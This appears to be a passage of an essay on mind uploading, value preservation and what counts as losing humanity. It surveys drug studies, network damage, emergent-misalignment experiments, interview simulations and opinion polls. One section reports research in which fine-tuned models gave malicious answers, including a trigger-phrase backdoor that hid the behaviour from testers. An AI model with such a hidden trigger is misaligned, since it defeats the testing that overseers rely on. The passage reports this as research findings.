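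A survey like this can't prove that the drugs were responsible, though doctors often see the compulsion fade when they reduce the dose. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004), in *By Carrot or by Stick*, found a likely reason. Parkinson's patients off their medication learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones, while those on it learned better from good outcomes. This is the same kind of error as in the betting example, and in some patients a change in one chemical system was apparently enough to produce it.

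Serotonin seems to affect how much people mind causing harm. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 175 healthy volunteers took a drug or a placebo. They then chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer, for either themselves or a stranger. Volunteers on the placebo gave up about 44p per shock to spare the stranger. Those who had taken one dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin, gave up about 73p. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, removed the usual tendency to care more about the stranger's pain than about one's own.

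A person's values can evidently survive a fair amount of chemical change. Five in six of the patients on agonists had none of the compulsions, and millions of people take antidepressants without seeming like different people to their families. But the drug studies show that an accurate connectome would not be enough by itself to preserve someone's values, because the same connectome can support noticeably different preferences.

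### Damage and redirection in artificial networks

Artificial neural networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, and some tolerate a lot of damage. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, deleted half the connections in language models that had about 175 billion, and the models performed almost as well as before without retraining. Engineers also routinely round each connection's strength from 16 bits to four, a process called quantisation, with little loss in performance.

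Optimists about uploading can reasonably find this encouraging, since brains evolved to work in noisier conditions than computer chips. But the engineers chose which connections to delete and adjusted the others to compensate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched instead for connections that mattered. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* reports that in one model with seven billion connections, deleting a single one turned its output into nonsense.

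*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that is harder to notice than a model producing nonsense. The researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

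The purpose of the code mattered more than the code itself. When the training examples had users asking for insecure code for a class on security, the model didn't become malicious. In another version, the experimenters trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase. It gave malicious answers only when the phrase was present, so anyone testing it without the phrase would have missed the problem.

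Later experiments made the effect both stronger and easier to undo. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and similar material. The models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time while remaining almost completely coherent, and a very small adjustment to the network could produce the effect. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred good examples restored a model's behaviour.

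These networks can keep their character after losing half their connections, but a little misleading experience can change it even when every connection is intact. The effect of a change depends much more on its direction than on its size. For an upload, that would make a small, consistent error in learning more worrying than many missing synapses.

The comparison between language models and people has limits. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains, so a little training may only change which one they imitate. A person who has spent forty years becoming kind may have no villainous character to switch to, and people don't usually become cruel after writing bad software for a week.

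### Imitating a person from an interview

Some people hope to reconstruct a person from what that person says, without copying the brain. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person. The participants took the survey themselves twice, two weeks apart, to show how consistent their own answers were.

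People matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, and the model matched those answers about 69% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that the model was 85% as accurate as the person, is the second rate divided by the first. The model's comparable score for predicting how people would behave in games with real money was lower, at 66%.

These numbers are weaker evidence about individuals than they seem. If three-quarters of people agree with a statement, a program that always answers "agree" is right 75% of the time without any information about the individual. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their imitations in 19 experiments. The imitations had access to hundreds of each person's earlier answers, but they were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without that information. The correlation between people's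 answers and their imitations' answers averaged about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

Better models and longer interviews will presumably improve these results. The tests would still measure what people say in a survey, which is a poor guide to what they would do with power, and two weeks is too short to show whether an imitation changes its mind as the person would. A copy made from a brain, if it worked, might do worse on a survey in its first version and yet contain the reasons behind the person's answers.

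### A test with trained animals

An experiment on animals could show much more directly whether an emulation keeps learned preferences. Researchers would give sugar to half of 20 flies with one smell and to the other half with a different smell. They would record which smell each fly preferred, then scan its brain and emulate it. The people running the emulations wouldn't know how each fly had been trained.

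If the emulations kept none of the flies' learning, they would choose the right smell about half the time. The chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right by luck is about 2%, and of getting all 20 right, less than one in a million. The method used for Eon's fly might well fail this test, because it estimates a connection's strength by counting synapses, and learning can weaken a synapse without removing it.

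Passing would show only that the emulation had retrieved the memory. The researchers could then reward the other smell instead of the first and measure how quickly each emulation changed its preference. Because the original flies would be dead, they would have to compare the emulations with living flies trained the same way. They could also make the emulations hungry, or leave them for several simulated days, and check whether the preference strengthened or faded as it does in real flies.

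The most useful step would be to damage the emulations on purpose. Researchers could delete scattered synapses from one set, remove dopamine from another and slightly alter the learning rule in a third. If the flies' ability to find their way failed before their preferences did, a bad copy would tend to be easy to detect. If the preferences failed first, the fear of a capable upload with the wrong values would have some experimental support. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, also propose using functional tests to decide which details an emulation needs.

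Nobody has done this. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* comes closest, proposing to record and scan five to 20 individual insects to see how they differ. Even that would be a considerable advance, because datasets that combine the activity and wiring of the same animal are still extremely rare.

A taste for one smell is also very different from loyalty or a sense of fairness. Prairie voles would make a better test, if researchers ever learn to emulate a mammal. A vole forms a lasting bond with its mate, and the bond depends on chemical signals that a wiring diagram doesn't show. If an emulated vole still sought out its own partner rather than other voles after several months, that would be the first real evidence that a copied brain can stay attached to a particular individual.

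## Which outcomes count as a loss of humanity?

Tests on flies and voles could show which preferences a copied brain keeps, but not how bad it would be to lose the others. Two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether humanity has survived in it, because they judge it by different standards. Most of the disagreement involves five of them:

- Species: biological humans don't die out.
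- People now alive: those who are living when the change begins survive it.
- Human values: whoever shapes the future still cares about things like love, fairness and knowledge, and acts accordingly.
- Conscious welfare: somebody, of whatever kind, has a life worth living.
- Open future: people or their successors can still change course, and are heading somewhere that people would endorse if they thought it over carefully.

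The table compares six outcomes using these standards. Biological humans are assumed to die out in every outcome except the last and possibly the one in which a single upload rules.

| Outcome | Species | People now alive | Human values | Conscious welfare | Open future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful uploads replace bodies | Lost | Disputed | Kept | Kept, if uploads are conscious | Kept |
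| One upload rules by its own preferences | Up to the ruler | Up to the ruler | One person's version | Up to the ruler | Lost |
| Uploads have altered emotions | Lost | Disputed | Partly lost | Kept, perhaps improved | Disputed |
| Conscious AIs pursue alien goals | Lost | Probably lost | Lost | Kept, if their lives go well | Lost |
| Capable systems feel nothing | Lost | Lost | Lost, or kept only outwardly | Lost | Lost |
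| Humans live on without influence | Kept | Kept | Kept only in private life | Kept | Lost |

Only the world of unfeeling systems comes close to being a loss by all five standards, which may be why people with very different views fear it. None of the six outcomes clearly meets all five.

### Where the standards conflict

Two of the outcomes count as a loss under either the species standard or the values standard, but not both. Faithful uploads are a loss only under the species standard, because the species ends but its values survive. The survival of humans without influence is a loss only under the values standard, because they lose almost everything they value outside their own homes.

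The species standard also treats very different endings alike. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile commentary on people who welcome human extinction, distinguishes those who want nobody like us to exist from those who want "posthuman" beings to replace us. *Homo sapiens* disappears either way, but most people would think it matters a good deal whether anyone is left. The survival of the species may therefore matter, but it can't be the only thing that does.

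Concern for people now alive covers only about the next century. Hardly anyone living today will be alive in 2150, so by this standard alone, an AI that wiped out a happy population in 2200 would have done nothing wrong. But by the other four standards, nothing would be lost if a successor killed all eight billion people alive today, raised a new generation from frozen embryos, taught them human values and then let them run the world. The species, its values, conscious welfare and an open future would all survive.

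Altering an upload's emotions can improve her welfare while weakening human values. Suppose designers shorten grief, so that she is cheerful the day after her husband dies. She suffers less, but if she hardly minds losing him, what she feels for him is arguably less than love. Few people would call it a loss if the designers had removed only her stage fright, so whether a change counts as a loss depends greatly on which emotion it affects.

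Conscious AIs with alien goals produce the same conflict on a larger scale. A galaxy of minds that love sorting gravel and spend their lives doing it would be a great success if only welfare counts. Most arguments for accepting replacement depend on giving welfare more weight than the other standards.

A single ruling upload might be kind and wise, and let most of what people care about flourish. The only clear failure would then be that nobody could change course, which is still serious because the upload might be wrong. Bostrom's 2002 list of shrieks includes a stable world government that acts on mistaken religious or ethical convictions and achieves only a small part of what it could have.

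### Telling moral progress from value drift

Gradual change is the hardest case, because there may be no single day on which anything goes wrong. Counting every change as a loss would also be absurd. In 1750 many European gentlemen thought it shameful to refuse a duel, and hardly anyone misses that attitude now. A useful standard has to separate this kind of progress from value drift.

One proposal is that a change is acceptable if the people involved consent to each step. Suppose an upload called Ruth can edit her own mind. She first dulls the panic she feels before deadlines. Later she shortens her grief, because copies of her colleagues end so often, and then weakens her attachment to friends who run too slowly to talk to. Each edit seems sensible to the Ruth who makes it. Eventually she is excellent at her work but no longer understands why anyone would want a friend.

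In a made-up example, Ruth starts with 20 commitments and accepts any edit that leaves at least 18 of her current ones in place. Each edit replaces one of the original 20, so it leaves 19 and she always agrees. By the same standard, the original Ruth would reject the version of her that exists after the third edit, which keeps only 17 of the original commitments. After 20 edits none remain, and the original Ruth would be appalled by the result, even though each version of her approved the next edit.

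Requiring consent at each step has two further problems. If hard-working uploads come to outnumber the rest, no individual has changed, so there is nobody to ask. The requirement can also block improvements such as the abolition of slavery, which many slaveholders never agreed to.

Another proposal is to ask whether the earlier self would accept the change. This rule would stop Ruth at the third edit, but it would also have prevented much moral progress. If a whole society adopted it, the founders would have a permanent veto over later generations, which is a form of lock-in. Giving the veto to each generation's parents instead would bring back Ruth's problem, because parents might accept their children's values even if the great-grandparents would have been horrified by them.

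The third proposal is to ask what the earlier self would think after reflection, with more knowledge, plenty of time and the best arguments on each side. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested a similar idea, "coherent extrapolated volition", as a goal for AI. A duellist might well change his mind after learning how many families duelling had ruined, but the first Ruth probably wouldn't change hers after learning that friendless uploads get more done.

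| Change | Consent at each step | Approval by the earlier self | Approval after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A society gives up duelling | Many object | Often refused | Probably given |
| Ruth edits herself 20 times | Given every time | Refused from the third edit | Probably refused |
| Hard-working uploads outnumber the rest | Nobody to ask | Refused | Probably refused |
| Uploads come to care about insects as much as people | Given | Probably refused | Nobody knows |

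Reflection does best on the familiar cases, but the last row shows its weakness. We are confident about duelling partly because we already know how that argument ended.

Reflection is also a chain of small steps. Ruth hears an argument, changes a little, and judges the next argument with a slightly different mind. A thousand years of this could take her as far from where she began as 20 edits would, so the proposal needs a rule about which steps count. A plausible rule is that a step counts only if she changes because of something she regards as a reason, such as a new fact or a conversation with somebody her choices affect. An edit, a reward or the disappearance of everyone who disagreed wouldn't count.

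One way to apply this rule is to tell people what caused the change. A man who gave up duelling after his brother died in a duel could say so without embarrassment. A worker who learned that she had lost interest in her friends because her employer had turned down a setting would have a reason to want it turned back up. But she might no longer care, so it would be safer to ask her both before and after the change.

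### Lost potential

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom centred his account on lost potential. He kept his 2002 definition of an existential risk almost unchanged, but specified that he meant the potential for desirable future development.

Faithful uploads wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe, but a permanent takeover by one egoistic upload would. So would a rich civilisation of machines that felt nothing, which Bostrom gave as an example of reaching advanced technology but failing to use it well. Humans' loss of influence would count only if they could never regain it, and even a dreadful century wouldn't count if people recovered.

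Altered emotions and alien goals are harder to classify because, as with shrieks, whether they count as a loss depends on what is desirable. Bostrom thought we might be deeply confused about our ultimate aims, so he concluded that we should preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. This conclusion is close to the open-future standard.

Gradual change shows that the word "potential" is ambiguous. After her last edit, Ruth could still restore her stored original in an afternoon, but she doesn't want to. She has lost very little if potential means what she is able to do, but a great deal if it means what she might realistically do, and in that case it's hard to say which edit was decisive. In practice, drift is less dangerous while people who haven't drifted can still reverse it.

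The emphasis on potential can also make people now alive count for almost nothing. Bostrom's conservative estimate was that the future could hold 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. If we simply add up lives, raising the chance of that future by one in a million is worth

10¹⁶ ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 billion lives,

which is more than everyone on Earth. A project that killed us all for a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds would come out ahead. Bostrom presented the priority on existential risk as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, and this sum is a good reason to treat it that way.

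### Whether value depends on us

People who accept the same standard may still disagree about why it is right. Moral realists think some things are good or bad regardless of how anyone feels about them. Subjectivists think value depends on what people care about, or would care about under better conditions.

For a moral realist, a change in people's values is progress if it brings them closer to the moral truth and drift if it takes them further from it. Preserving human values perfectly could therefore be a disaster if those values were wrong, and AIs with alien goals might be right where we are mistaken. But realists can't detect moral truth directly, so they have to rely on argument and reflection like everyone else.

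For a subjectivist, whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on whose attitudes we judge it by, so a galaxy of gravel sorters is a terrible waste to us and a triumph to them. A subjectivist can still fight the gravel sorters with complete conviction, because she cares about what they would destroy. But she can't say they are making a mistake by a standard independent of anyone's attitudes.

The difference between moral realism and subjectivism would matter most if a superintelligence claimed to have discovered the moral truth and tried to overrule everyone. A realist who trusted it would have a reason to let it do so, while a subjectivist would want to know whether people would accept its conclusions on reflection. For now, both have reasons to keep future options open, since our present values may be mistaken and people haven't finished working out what they want.

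### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then tested a thought experiment adapted from Derek Parfit, which compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The step from no deaths to 80% is worse if the deaths matter most, but the step from 80% to 100% is worse if the loss of humanity's future matters more, because the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild.

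They asked 1,251 British and 855 American adults this question, randomly assigning each person to one of five versions. The table gives the percentage who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
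| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The American result for childlessness could easily be due to chance, but the rest of the pattern held in both countries. Without a prompt, most people seem to think first about the victims, which is closest to the standard based on people now alive. They give more weight to the future when told it will be wonderful. This fits Bostrom's emphasis on potential better than it fits an attachment to the species for its own sake.

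The experiment is less informative about successors such as uploads or AIs. People given the utopia version were told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so they were not considering a world in which successors carried these on.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found similar opinions in the United States and China. In samples of 185 Americans, 143 Chinese people and another 251 Americans, 66% to 70% said that extinction within a century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The most popular reasons for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused a lot of suffering. They thought a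 painless extinction would be less bad, though on average still bad.

### What people say about uploading and replacement

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot and three studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read about a scientist who takes tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's function to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated whether he had acted wrongly.

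In a study of 160 visitors to a Finnish library, researchers varied whether the scientist woke up in a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. This made no significant difference. In another study, with 221 people, whether his heart stopped or kept beating also made no significant difference. However, the library study had only about 40 people in each group, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

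People who cared more about moral purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn the scientist, while those who liked science fiction tended to approve. In the largest study, of 303 Finnish students, these three traits explained only about 9% of the variation in judgments. The story also settles the difficult questions in advance, because the scientist wakes up and is evidently himself.

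In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues gave a similar story to 1,007 people online. On a seven-point scale, average approval was 4.6 among people who didn't believe in an afterlife, 4.2 among those who were unsure and 3.9 among believers. People who felt strongly that their own lives mattered also approved somewhat less. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. Approving of one volunteer's upload is also very different from wanting uploads to replace everybody.

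Recent polls about AI mostly measure what people fear or expect:

- The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that "replacement" and "extinction" were among the top reasons people gave for not developing it. People were rating reasons that the pollsters supplied.
- Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 American adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans in the summer of 2025. This is the nearest of these polls to the case of humans who live on without influence.
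- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only about 2% both thought so and ranked AI among their top two issues.

A July 2025 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center comes closer to addressing gradual change. The center asked Americans how AI might alter human traits, including people's ability to act independently and their trust in shared values. Elon University's *Poll* gives the sample as 1,005 adults. These adults were considerably more negative than several hundred experts about AI's effects on curiosity, creativity and decision-making. Their answers are forecasts, and someone could expect a trait to weaken without thinking the loss would matter much.

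### What opinion can and cannot settle

Surveys can show whether people who claim to speak for human values are describing what most humans care about. They can also indicate whether people would consent to a change such as uploading. If half the population objected and a government uploaded everyone anyway, it would have taken away people's control of their future, however good the copies were.

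Surveys can't show whether uploads are conscious or whether a change in attitudes is an improvement. Their results also depend heavily on wording. Coleman and colleagues questioned two American samples. In one, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When people in the other ranked it against seven other problems, it came sixth on average, behind homelessness and law and order.

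People's first answers also don't reveal what they would think after reflection. In Schubert and colleagues' British sample, a short reminder about the long term more than doubled the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse. But Coleman and colleagues found that 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to weigh unlikely but enormous losses didn't change how much priority people gave to preventing extinction.

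A more useful survey would describe all six outcomes, give people several days to debate them with others who disagreed, and record which judgments changed. It would still leave out most of the people affected by whatever happens, because they haven't been born.
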